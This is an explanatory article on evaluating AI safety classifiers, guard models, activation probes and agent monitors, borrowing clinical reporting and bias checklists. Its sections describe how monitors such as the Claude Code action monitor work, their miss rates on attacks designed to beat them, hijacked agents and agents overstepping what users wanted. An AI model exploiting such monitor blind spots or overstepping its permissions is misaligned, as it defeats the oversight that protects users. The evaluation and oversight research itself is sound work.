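# Reporting and risk-of-bias standards for AI safety classifiers, borrowed from clinical prediction

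## Safety classifiers and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier, or detector, is a program that reads a prompt, a response, an agent's actions or a model's internal activations and gives it a safety score or label. Companies that run large language models use detectors to block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, to cut off answers that become dangerous partway through and, more recently, to stop AI agents from taking destructive actions on a user's computer. Most production deployments now have one detector checking the model's inputs and another checking its outputs, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026).

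Developers often sum up a new detector in one number. *Shieldstral* (2026), the paper that the French company Mistral released with its detector of the same name in August 2026, ranked the detector first on text, with an average F1 of 84.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful cases that a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. A company choosing a detector, or a regulator deciding whether to accept one as a safeguard, also needs to know how many ordinary messages it would block in a day and whose definition of harm it applies, and the F1 figure doesn't show either.

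AI developers have no agreed list of things to report, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that they have no common standard for evaluating detectors either. Clinical researchers have reporting lists for prediction models (TRIPOD+AI) and for studies of diagnostic accuracy (STARD-AI). They also have PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging risk of bias, which is the potential for systematic error in a study's estimate of performance. How much of this guidance applies to detectors depends on what detectors do and how people count their errors.

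### What detectors read and return

A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model. It screens the text going into or out of another model, called the watched model. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out that this leaves the watched model unchanged. Many guard models learn a fixed list of harms in training. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has fourteen categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. In an example from NVIDIA, which hosts the model, Llama Guard 4 responds to the prompt "how do I make a bomb?" with the word "unsafe" and the code S9, which stands for indiscriminate weapons.

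A safety classifier, or guard, can check the watched model's input, its output, or both. An input guard catches a bad request before the watched model processes it. An output guard acts only if the response is unsafe, so the watched model can still answer a bad request safely. But if an application shows text as it is generated, the user may see the harmful part before an output guard has checked the whole response. Lenin and colleagues address this by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) as the watched model produces it. HaloGuard 2.0 raises an alert when the probability of harm reaches 0.975 on one token or 0.70 on two in a row. The application can then stop the text, replace the rest, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer.

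A guard's verdict may not depend on all of the input it receives. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their guard on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the response. This failure could not be seen in its average F1, which was 72.8%. A second round of training on responses built around these failures raised the average F1 to 83.6%.

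Other guard models apply a policy that the user supplies at run time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A conventional classifier instead infers its policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Shieldstral also takes its policy at run time, as a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and returns a score between 0 and 1. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) justifies this design on the grounds that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

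Despite the flexibility of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it. It is also slow and expensive to run on all content, so for its own products OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to the reasoning model. A published score for this kind of detector applies to the model combined with the policy text its testers wrote, so it does not describe how the model performs with a buyer's different policy.

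A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies the activations at each token by a learned set of weights, averages the results and compares the average with a threshold. The monitored model already computes those activations, so the only extra computation is running the probe. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. However, a probe is specific to the model whose activations it was trained on.

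Probes usually work as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. The system passes requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. Google DeepMind has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computing, but the user never notices it. Over one month of real traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, but little can be inferred from that figure about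 how often the probe alone raised a false alarm.

The remaining kind of detector monitors AI agents. An agent works in steps: it takes an action, such as running a command, and receives an observation, such as the command's output. The full record of these steps is called a trace, or trajectory. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a monitor that reads every action and observation and labels the whole trace safe or unsafe, with a diagnosis of where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm could follow. A guard that reads only the last message would miss an agent that leaked a password at its third step and closed with a harmless summary. A monitor can read the trace after the session ends, when it is too late to prevent harm, or it can read the history so far plus the next proposed action, while that action can still be stopped.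 *StepGuard* (2026) trains one model to do both.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in that blocking position. Claude Code is a coding agent, and the monitor checks its shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before they run. The monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a human. The company made this the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

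These kinds overlap. The detector in *Agent Safety From Within*, for instance, scores whole agent traces using a model's internal states, so it is both a trace monitor and a probe.

### Counting the errors: detector A

Suppose detector A screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
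| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the common measures except one come straight from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Detector A |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all messages that are harmful | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of harmful messages that the detector flags | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless messages that the detector flags | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
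| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 90 / 585 = 15.4% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | (2 × 90) / (2 × 90 + 495 + 10) = 26.3% |

Some developers report a miss rate, or false negative rate, in place of recall. It is one minus recall, so 10% here.

Because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, a false positive rate of 5% means that more than five in six of detector A's 585 alerts are false. This problem does not show in overall accuracy, which *AgentDoG* uses for its headline chart. Detector A gives the right verdict on 95% of messages, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 99%.

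F1 avoids that problem because it ignores the 9,405 harmless messages that the detector correctly let through, but it doesn't show whether a detector's errors are mostly missed harmful messages or false alerts. Suppose another detector catches only 16 of the 100 harmful messages and raises 6 false alerts. Its F1 is 26.2%, practically the same as detector A's, although it misses 84 harmful messages while detector A misses 10 and raises 495 false alerts. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, is therefore too generous in calling F1 "a reliable indicator" of whether a guard's judgments are correct. F1 also depends on the test set, since precision falls as harmful cases get rarer. On public benchmarks, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a recall of 90.5% for its smaller model, close to detector A's, and a precision of 91.8%, six times detector A's. Its buyers will see that precision only if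 their traffic resembles the benchmarks.

Reporting the two error rates separately helps a good deal. NVIDIA's hosted page for Llama Guard 4 lists a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on English text, alongside the F1 of 61%. From the recall, a buyer can see that the model missed nearly a third of the harmful responses in Meta's own test set.

Both rates depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert. *Shieldstral* sets it at 0.5. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts and more misses, so researchers often fix the false positive rate in advance and report the resulting recall. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which compares detectors that read internal activations, uses a false positive rate of 5% to match earlier studies and 1% as the stricter setting for deployment. At 1%, detector A would raise 99 false alerts instead of 495, but readers cannot tell from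 the table how many of its 90 true alerts would remain.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons before it answers and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. When false positives were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

The table omits AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks perfectly has an AUROC of 1. Computing it requires the detector's scores. Detector A's two error rates are consistent with any AUROC between 0.855 and 0.995, a range that includes both mediocre and excellent detectors. Buyers also cannot infer from a high AUROC what recall to expect at the threshold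 they will use, or whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm, which is a matter of calibration.

Recall also depends on which harmful cases the testers collected. The version of the Claude Code monitor that Anthropic first described missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. That 17% is only nine cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a later version missed 11% of the dangerous commands that researchers planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who missed 86%. It also reports that a later version missed 7% of a set of attacks that the safety firm Apollo Research had designed to beat the monitor. Anthropic warns readers not to take the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

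### Why medicine comes to mind

A doctor uses a risk model for heart disease in much the same way that an application uses a detector. The model turns a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol into a score, and the doctor prescribes a drug if the score is above some threshold. If the model is wrong, a patient takes pills unnecessarily or has a heart attack that treatment might have prevented. If a detector is wrong, the application refuses a nurse's question about overdose thresholds or lets a synthesis route through. Doctors use equivalent metrics, with "sensitivity" for recall, "positive predictive value" for precision, and "specificity" for one minus the false positive rate.

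The Claude Code monitor checks actions in two stages, much as medical screening programmes test patients. Those programmes give everyone a cheap test that misses few cases, then give those who test positive a more exact one. The monitor's quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of real actions and missed 6.6% of the overstepping ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks only the flagged actions, cut the false positives to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. As in a clinic, whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

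Safety classifiers differ from clinical tests in two obvious ways. First, people who want a harmful answer may write their input to evade the classifier. Second, the definition of "harmful" depends on the policy, so two deployers can disagree about the same message without either being wrong.

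## What TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

Before relying on a published performance figure, readers need to check whether the study reports enough for them to judge it, whether the figure is biased, and whether the study is similar enough to their own use to be relevant. TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI cover reporting, and PROBAST+AI covers bias and applicability.

Detector A, the invented detector from the previous section, catches 90 of 100 harmful messages. Suppose the people who labelled those messages found 30 of them hard to judge. The detector catches 69 of the 70 clear messages but only 21 of the 30 hard ones. If the developers drop the hard messages before testing, they can publish a recall of 98.6%. They can also state exactly how many messages they dropped and why, as both reporting lists require. This full reporting lets a careful reader see why the recall is almost nine points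 too high, but it doesn't correct the figure.

Now suppose the developers keep all 100 messages and publish a figure of 90%. That is a fair estimate for the chat messages they tested, but it is of little use to a bank that wants to screen a coding agent's shell commands, even if the report is complete.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) also separates bias from imprecision. Bias can push a figure up or down, and more cases of the same kind do not remove it. Imprecision comes from testing on too few cases. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for its Claude Code monitor is imprecise for that reason, whether or not it is biased.

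### Why medicine wrote them

Poor reporting in medicine is much older than AI. The original STARD list appeared in 2003. *STARD 2015*, which revised that list, reports that the STARD group chose the original items to help readers judge bias and applicability. TRIPOD followed in 2015 and PROBAST in 2019.

Collins (2025), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*, cites a review of 228 articles presenting 408 models for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The review dates from when most models were still regression equations. In 78% of cases the researchers had not checked calibration, so nobody knew whether the stated risks were accurate. In 70% they had not published the model itself, for instance as an equation, so nobody else could use or test it. In 12% they had not named the modelling method.

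Collins also shows that, of 306,888 AUROC values taken from medical abstracts, too many are just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few are just below. This suggests that some researchers adjust their analysis until the result exceeds a round number.

Machine learning then made models easier to produce, and covid-19 gave many teams a reason to produce them. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) cites at least 731 studies of covid-19 prediction models from the first 12 months of the pandemic. Moons and colleagues cite 381 models that predicted the course of the disease, all from the first 15 months. The leaders of the TRIPOD revision had announced it before the pandemic, in April 2019. The pandemic did shape PROBAST+AI, because the team began by surveying more than 50 people who had used the older version on covid-19 models.

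### TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. In medicine, such a model estimates the chance that a patient has a condition or will develop it. The checklist has 27 main items, divided into 52 sub-items, and abstracts have a separate 13-item checklist. Most items apply to both development and testing, but some apply only to one or the other. Collins and colleagues recommend that authors submit a completed copy showing where each item appears in the paper.

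The team chose the items through a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals anonymously, see how the group rated them and then rate again. It started with 65 candidates, and 170 people took part in the first round and 200 in the second. Participants at a meeting in July 2022 then discussed and voted on 17 items that were new, reworded or still in dispute.

The 2015 TRIPOD list was mainly about regression models, which a paper can print as an equation. Authors can't do that with a neural network, so TRIPOD+AI covers models of any type. It also adds material on fairness, open science (protocols, registration, data and code) and involving patients and the public. Authors should now report performance for key subgroups as well as overall.

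Several items would change what a reader learns about a detector:

- Under item 3b, authors describe the target population, the purpose of the model and its intended users.
- Under item 8, they define the outcome, describe the people who judged it if the judgement was subjective, and report any steps taken to blind them. For a detector, the outcome is the label "harmful".
- Under item 15, they state what the model returns and how they arrived at any threshold. For HaloGuard 2.0, this would mean explaining where its two alert levels come from.
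- Under item 16, they list the differences between the development data and the test data.
- Under item 22, they give enough detail for outsiders to run the model, along with any restrictions on access. An application programming interface is enough, so a company could keep its detector's weights secret and still comply.
- Under item 23a, they give performance with confidence intervals.

None of this requires authors to do a study well. They can satisfy the protocol item by stating that they had no protocol, and if they don't know something the list covers, they can say so. Collins and colleagues write that the list is not a tool for appraising quality and refer readers to PROBAST for that.

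A more awkward limit for guard models is that Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models when they wrote TRIPOD+AI. They aimed it mainly at models that do not generate text, though they think many of the principles carry over. A separate checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, came out in 2025. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes it as having items for different study designs and tasks, and as emphasizing transparency and reporting performance for each task.

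It is unclear which of the two a guard model falls under. Its developers start from a language model, but it returns a label or a score, which is the kind of output TRIPOD+AI covers. It probably makes sense to follow TRIPOD+AI for the performance figures and add the details specific to language models, especially the prompt. The primer recommends publishing the prompt whenever a language model is the evaluator.

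### STARD-AI

STARD-AI covers a narrower kind of study, in which researchers run a test on a group of people and compare the results with the best available method of finding out who has the condition. They call the test the index test and the method the reference standard. For a safety classifier, the detector is the index test, and the reference standard is whatever procedure was used to decide which messages were harmful.

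*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) has 18 new or modified items, developed through a Delphi process with more than 240 participants. It encourages authors to describe how they handled their datasets, how the AI test works, how they evaluated it, and what they did about algorithmic bias and fairness.

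The full list has 40 items, and item 30 may be the most useful for detectors. This item is a cross-tabulation of the test results against the reference standard, which gives the same four counts as detector A's table. Readers can also use these counts to recalculate precision for traffic in which harm is rarer.

Item 15c requires authors to say whether they fixed the threshold in advance or found it while exploring the data. Item 17b requires them to state whether the people applying the reference standard could see the test's results. Under item 26, they report how severe the disease was in those who had it and what other conditions the rest had. In a detector study, that would mean reporting how blatant the harmful messages were and how many of the harmless ones looked harmful, like a nurse's question about overdose thresholds. Under item 28, authors say whether the condition is distributed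 in the data as it would be in the intended population. Many detector studies would have to answer no, because a test set with 1% harmful messages must be very large to contain enough of them.

*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* circulated with one study of diagnosis from acoustic recordings shows how researchers use the form. They wrote a location next to most items, such as "Methods; Statistical analysis; paragraph 1", and left eight of the 40 blank, including the intended sample size, adverse events, registration, the protocol, funding, and the availability of data and code. Some blanks may be justified, because the item on error analysis and fairness applies only if the researchers did such an analysis. But the items on sample size and data availability apply to every study. The form makes those gaps easy to spot. It's less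 helpful for completed items, since a paragraph reference only shows where the researchers think they covered something.

### PROBAST+AI

PROBAST+AI is for people judging a study, such as reviewers, regulators or prospective buyers. It divides a study into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), outcome, and analysis. For a guard model, the "participants" would be messages or agent traces, and the predictor would be the guard's input text.

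Assessors answer 16 questions about the model's development and 18 about its evaluation. The same 11 questions cover the first three domains in both parts, for example "Did the inclusions and exclusions of study participants result in a representative dataset?" The analysis domain adds five questions for development and seven for evaluation.

The older PROBAST used "risk of bias" for problems in both development and evaluation. PROBAST+AI keeps the term for evaluation and uses "quality" for development. It compares a model with a drug or a medical device, which a company manufactures once and researchers may then test many times. A flaw in development produces a worse model, while a flaw in evaluation produces a wrong estimate of how good the model is. A careful tester can therefore publish a trustworthy figure for a badly built detector. A laboratory that tests someone else's guard model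 on new data needs only the evaluation part of PROBAST+AI and does not have to know how the developers trained the model.

Assessors first write down their intended use, including the population, outcome and setting. They then classify the study as development, evaluation or both. They answer each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", "no information" or "not applicable", where "no" marks a possible problem. They use the answers to rate each domain's risk of bias as low, high or unclear, and then give an overall rating. "Unclear" is for studies that report too little to judge.

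Assessors have a good deal of discretion. A single "no" does not automatically make a domain high risk, and assessors can revise the overall rating. In one example from Moons and colleagues, nobody has tested a model on outside data, which might make the analysis domain high risk. Assessors may still rate the study low risk overall if the developers used a large dataset and some form of internal validation, and the other domains are sound. That seems too generous for safety classifiers, because a large dataset from one source gives little protection against evasive wording that nobody had tried when the developers collected the data. None of the 34 questions deals with inputs written to evade the model.

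For the first three domains, assessors separately rate applicability, meaning whether the study's participants, predictors and outcome match their own intended use. This largely deals with the problem that the definition of "harmful" depends on the deployer's policy. A cybersecurity firm and a mental-health service can agree that a study is at low risk of bias, and the firm can still reject it because the testers counted malware analysis as harmful.

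The team started with 26 candidate questions and ran three Delphi rounds, including a question only if at least 80% of respondents agreed. The rounds had 95, 144 and 131 respondents, each fewer than half of those invited. In October 2023, 26 people met to discuss ten new or reworded questions. The final questions reflect what interested experts consider important, but the experts' agreement doesn't show that the questions identify biased studies.

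The three instruments overlap a lot, but none of them covers everything that a reader of a detector study would want.

| What a reader needs to know | TRIPOD+AI item | STARD-AI item | PROBAST+AI evaluation question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should use the model, and for what | 3b | 3, 15d, 34 | Applicability ratings |
| Where the test cases came from | 5a–6b | 7–11 | 1.1–1.3 |
| How someone decided the correct answers | 8a–8c | 12, 16a–16c, 17b | 3.1–3.3 |
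| How the authors chose the threshold | 15 | 15c | None |
| How the test data differ from the development data | 16, 20c | 29 | 4.5 (leakage only) |
| Whether the test was large enough | 10 | 22 | 4.2 |
| Counts of right and wrong verdicts | None | 30 | None |
| Margins of error | 23a | 31 | None |
| Calibration | 12e | None | 4.7 |

TRIPOD+AI doesn't require developers to publish the four counts, and STARD-AI doesn't require them to check calibration. STARD-AI is the closer fit for a detector that returns only "safe" or "unsafe". A detector that returns a probability also needs the calibration item from TRIPOD+AI.

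### Whether authors follow the lists

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that 53 studies met an average of 34% of the applicable reporting items. Studies using conventional statistics met 38%, and those using machine learning met 28%. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the reviewers used the 2015 TRIPOD checklist for the conventional studies and the newer, longer TRIPOD+AI checklist for the machine-learning studies.

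Other reviews have found better adherence. In *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, 30 studies of oesophageal cancer met a median of 65% of the TRIPOD+AI criteria. Nearly all described how they had built the model, but only 23% shared its code and 17% considered fairness. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* applied the criteria to nine studies of language models that read pathology reports. All nine fully described their eligibility criteria, but four made their code available, two had registered a protocol, and one fully reported its approach to fairness. Authors seem to report what they would have written down anyway and skip the items that require extra work or invite scrutiny.

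Percentages from different reviews are hard to compare because reviewers count items differently. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, offers a standard scoring tool that splits the list into 136 elements. This should make scores more consistent, but reviewers still have to check each paper for up to 136 elements.

There is some evidence that STARD has raised adherence over time. *STARD 2015* reports an average gain of 1.4 items since 2003, on a list that had 25 items according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared diagnostic studies from 2015 and 2019, before and after STARD became compulsory, and found a rise of 2.2 points out of 29. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in publishing over the same years may account for part of these gains.

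Early results for TRIPOD+AI are poor. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* looked at 522 abstracts about AI in orthopaedic surgery, 214 from before the checklist was published and 308 from the 18 months after. No abstract in either period met all four of the abstract items that the researchers checked. The share giving both the number of participants and the number of outcome events rose from 33% to 40%, which could be due to chance. However, it is hard to fit every item into an abstract, and many of the later papers were probably under way before their authors had heard of the checklist.

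The lists' supporters don't claim quick results. *STARD 2015* calls the situation "far from optimal". Collins describes reporting guidelines as reminders and recommendations rather than requirements, though Collins and colleagues want journal editors to enforce the list and funders to ask applicants how they will comply with it. The STARD figures give this some support, since the larger gain came where using the list was compulsory. But enforcement by editors and funders would help medicine more than AI safety, because a company can release a detector with a web page or a paper that no editor has seen. Pressure would have to come from customers, regulators or the platforms that host the models.

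### Whether PROBAST raters agree

A rating of "high risk of bias" is of little use if another assessor would rate the same study differently. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023) had six raters who had never used the original PROBAST apply it to 20 studies, using only the published guidance. Their agreement on the overall rating was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

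The raters then attended training sessions, discussed their disagreements and wrote a manual with rules for melanoma studies. On the next 22 studies, agreement on the overall rating rose to about 0.48. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that raters need training and field-specific rules to use PROBAST reliably. They add that members of a group may agree only because they have developed shared habits, and that another group could develop different ones.

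Agreement was highest in the outcome domain, at 0.54 before training and 0.78 after. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this to melanoma having an established definition and standard diagnostic procedures. Safety classifiers have no equivalent, so assessors applying PROBAST+AI to detector studies could easily disagree most in the outcome domain.

In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021) had pairs of reviewers assess 102 models, mostly for stroke and heart disease. The two reviewers gave the same overall rating 90% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.33, because they rated 98 of the 102 models high risk, and two people who nearly always choose "high" will nearly always agree by chance. PROBAST's defenders can fairly answer that a chance-corrected score understates agreement when almost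 every study really is bad. Experienced reviewers of covid-19 models have also agreed well on overall ratings, though less well on individual questions.

A tool that rates 96% of models as high risk may seem little use for telling them apart, so Venema and colleagues checked whether PROBAST's ratings predicted later performance. They cut PROBAST down to six questions, which gave almost the same verdicts as the full version, and applied them to 556 models that had later been tested on new patients. They measured what share of its AUROC above 0.5 (the level of guessing) each model lost in the new test. High-risk models lost a median of 11.7% and low-risk models 0.9%. A model that started at an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.765 with the high-risk loss and 0.797 with the low-risk loss.

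This is the best evidence that the ratings are meaningful, though only 28 of the 1,147 comparisons involved a low-risk model. It is weaker evidence for using PROBAST+AI on detectors. Five of the six questions come from the analysis domain and cover issues such as the number of outcome events per variable and whether the researchers picked predictors one at a time. These concerns apply to regression models built from a table of patient measurements, not to a guard model that reads raw text. The questions about participants and outcomes carry over to detectors far more easily, but they added little to the ratings in this study.

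### A language model as the index test

At least one researcher has already applied STARD-AI to something very close to a safety classifier. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested whether a special prompt would stop language models from giving confident medical advice based on too little information. The prompt made a model list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked before answering. Four models each answered 300 cases, once with an ordinary prompt and once with the special one. Another language model, GPT-5.4-nano, then judged whether each answer was unsafely overconfident.

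Afrasyab treated this judge as the index test. The reference standard was Claude Sonnet 5, a second judge from a different company, together with three physicians who rated a sample of answers without knowing either judge's decisions.

With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the special prompt cut unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7%, a reduction of 24.7 points before rounding. With Claude Sonnet 5 judging the same answers, the reduction was 13.1 points. The judges' labels differed on about a third of all the answers they both scored. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,147 answers unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 labelled safe, while the reverse happened for 15. The two physicians whose ratings Afrasyab considered reliable reviewed 46 of the disputed answers and agreed with Claude Sonnet 5's labels on all of them.

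In a further sample of 66 answers, a majority of the physicians called six unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six and about 27 of the 60 safe ones, for a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 45%. With only six unsafe answers, the true recall could be as low as 61%.

Afrasyab published a completed checklist with the paper, and it marks three groups of items as not applicable:

- Enrolling patients in advance, consent, randomisation, concealing who gets which treatment, and trial registration. These come from CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, two lists for clinical trials.
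- How clinicians interact with the system, how it fits into their work, and safety monitoring in the clinic. These come from DECIDE-AI, a list for early tests of AI in patient care.
- Patient outcomes, because the study measured a label on a response and not anyone's health.

Afrasyab attributes none of the exclusions to STARD-AI. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use STARD-AI on detectors, but Afrasyab did not test the full list. The paper's new checklist draws on the "applicable principles" of several guidelines and has no row for the cross-tabulation in STARD-AI's item 30 or for item 28, on whether the data match the intended population.

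The remaining 36 rows are all marked "Yes". The study is therefore fully reported by its own checklist, but its headline figure still nearly halves when another judge does the scoring. Afrasyab acknowledges this and advises readers to trust the direction of the effect but not its size. They can follow that advice only because the paper includes the second judge and the physicians, since the 24.7 points would have looked reliable from GPT-5.4-nano's verdicts alone.

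STARD-AI also leaves out details that matter a great deal when the test is a language model. Item 15a requires a description of the index test "in sufficient detail to allow replication", but doesn't specify what to include. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a more specific list for AI judges. A report would give the model version, full prompts, scoring rubric, example answers, decoding settings and tools, along with any criteria considered but dropped from the rubric. If several models judge together, it would also give how often they make the same mistakes, measured against labels that clinicians produced independently. For tasks with many steps, it would state how much of the earlier context the judge was given and whether the judge reviewed the actions and tool calls or only the transcript. Developers of agent monitors could adopt that last item almost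 word for word. The Claude Code monitor receives the agent's commands but not its explanations, and readers need to know that before comparing its miss rate with that of a monitor that receives both.

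## Which cases are in the development and test data

When assessors apply PROBAST+AI's participants domain to a safety classifier, they can count one prompt, one conversation or one agent session as a participant, and the choice changes the error rates. Suppose an agent monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and a single flagged step raises an alert on the whole session. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 18% of harmless 20-step sessions. Errors within a session probably cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but anyone who reads the 1% as a rate per session will expect too few false alerts.

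### The three questions about participants

Moons and colleagues ask whether the data sources and study design were appropriate, and whether the inclusions and exclusions left a representative dataset.

The text in a safety dataset can come from a language model, paid writers, published attacks or real traffic. Prompts written by a model are cheap and can cover harms that rarely occur. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 safety policies and had language models with little safety training write examples that broke the rules. Their benchmark has more than 100,000 examples in eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity.

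A benchmark built this way covers the rules on its authors' list, but not in the proportions in which real users break them. Those proportions matter because a guard's recall can vary widely between kinds of harm. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples and 3.4% of those based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its overall recall could fall almost anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix of examples.

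Even for a single harm, the source of the queries affects how often guard models flag exchanges. *NodeSyn* (2026) compares three sets of self-harm queries by having language models answer them and guard models judge the exchanges. One guard flagged 0.07% of exchanges that began with human-written queries, 0.19% with ordinary synthetic queries and 0.56% with NodeSyn's more structured synthetic queries. Another guard flagged slightly fewer exchanges for ordinary synthetic queries than for human-written ones. These flag rates do not measure recall, because some queries may have drawn more harmful answers than others. But a developer who describes the source only as "self-harm prompts" omits a detail that changed one guard's flag rate eightfold.

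Using real traffic avoids the problem of invented prompts, but only if the developers sample it fairly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six test sets from the production traffic of Sangfor, a company that runs its own guard model. They contain harmful cases that the guard had missed and harmless traffic that it had wrongly flagged. Where there were too few of these, staff wrote difficult harmless cases. The original guard will do badly on its own past mistakes almost by definition, so nearly any replacement will look like an improvement. However, three other base models trained on the same original data also started with low scores, so the weaknesses were not peculiar to one model. These sets are useful for checking whether an update fixes known failures, but not for estimating how often the guard makes mistakes in ordinary use.

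The study design question is about how the harmful and harmless cases came to be in the same dataset. In a cohort design, researchers collect a group first and then find out who has the condition. In a case-control design, they collect people with and without the condition separately. The 2019 version of PROBAST listed cohorts, randomised trials and nested case-control studies (described below) as examples of appropriate sources. According to *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, 30 of 37 validation analyses of cancer models met that standard. Many public safety benchmarks probably would not, because their developers collected the attacks and the harmless requests from separate sources.

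Exclusions can bias a dataset even when the source and design are sound. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) report an example in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They removed recorded agent runs with fewer than two tool calls, which excluded 236 of 628 harmless runs (38%) but only 70 of 2,364 hijacked ones (3%). Run length was already a clue to whether an attacker had hijacked the run, so the filter changed how hard the test was. Researchers could easily describe such a step as "cleaning" and never publish the counts.

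Whether test data are representative also depends on the detector's place in the pipeline. If a probe screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious messages, the classifier behind it will rarely receive an ordinary request, so its developers should test it on the messages the probe passes on.

### Obvious cases and obvious non-cases

A test looks better than it is if researchers try it only on very ill and perfectly healthy people, a problem called spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that case-control studies tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. It cites Lijmer and colleagues' review of 184 diagnostic studies, in which case-control designs overstated performance about threefold compared with cohort designs.

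That threefold difference is in the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make the test appear to have about 87% sensitivity and 87% specificity.

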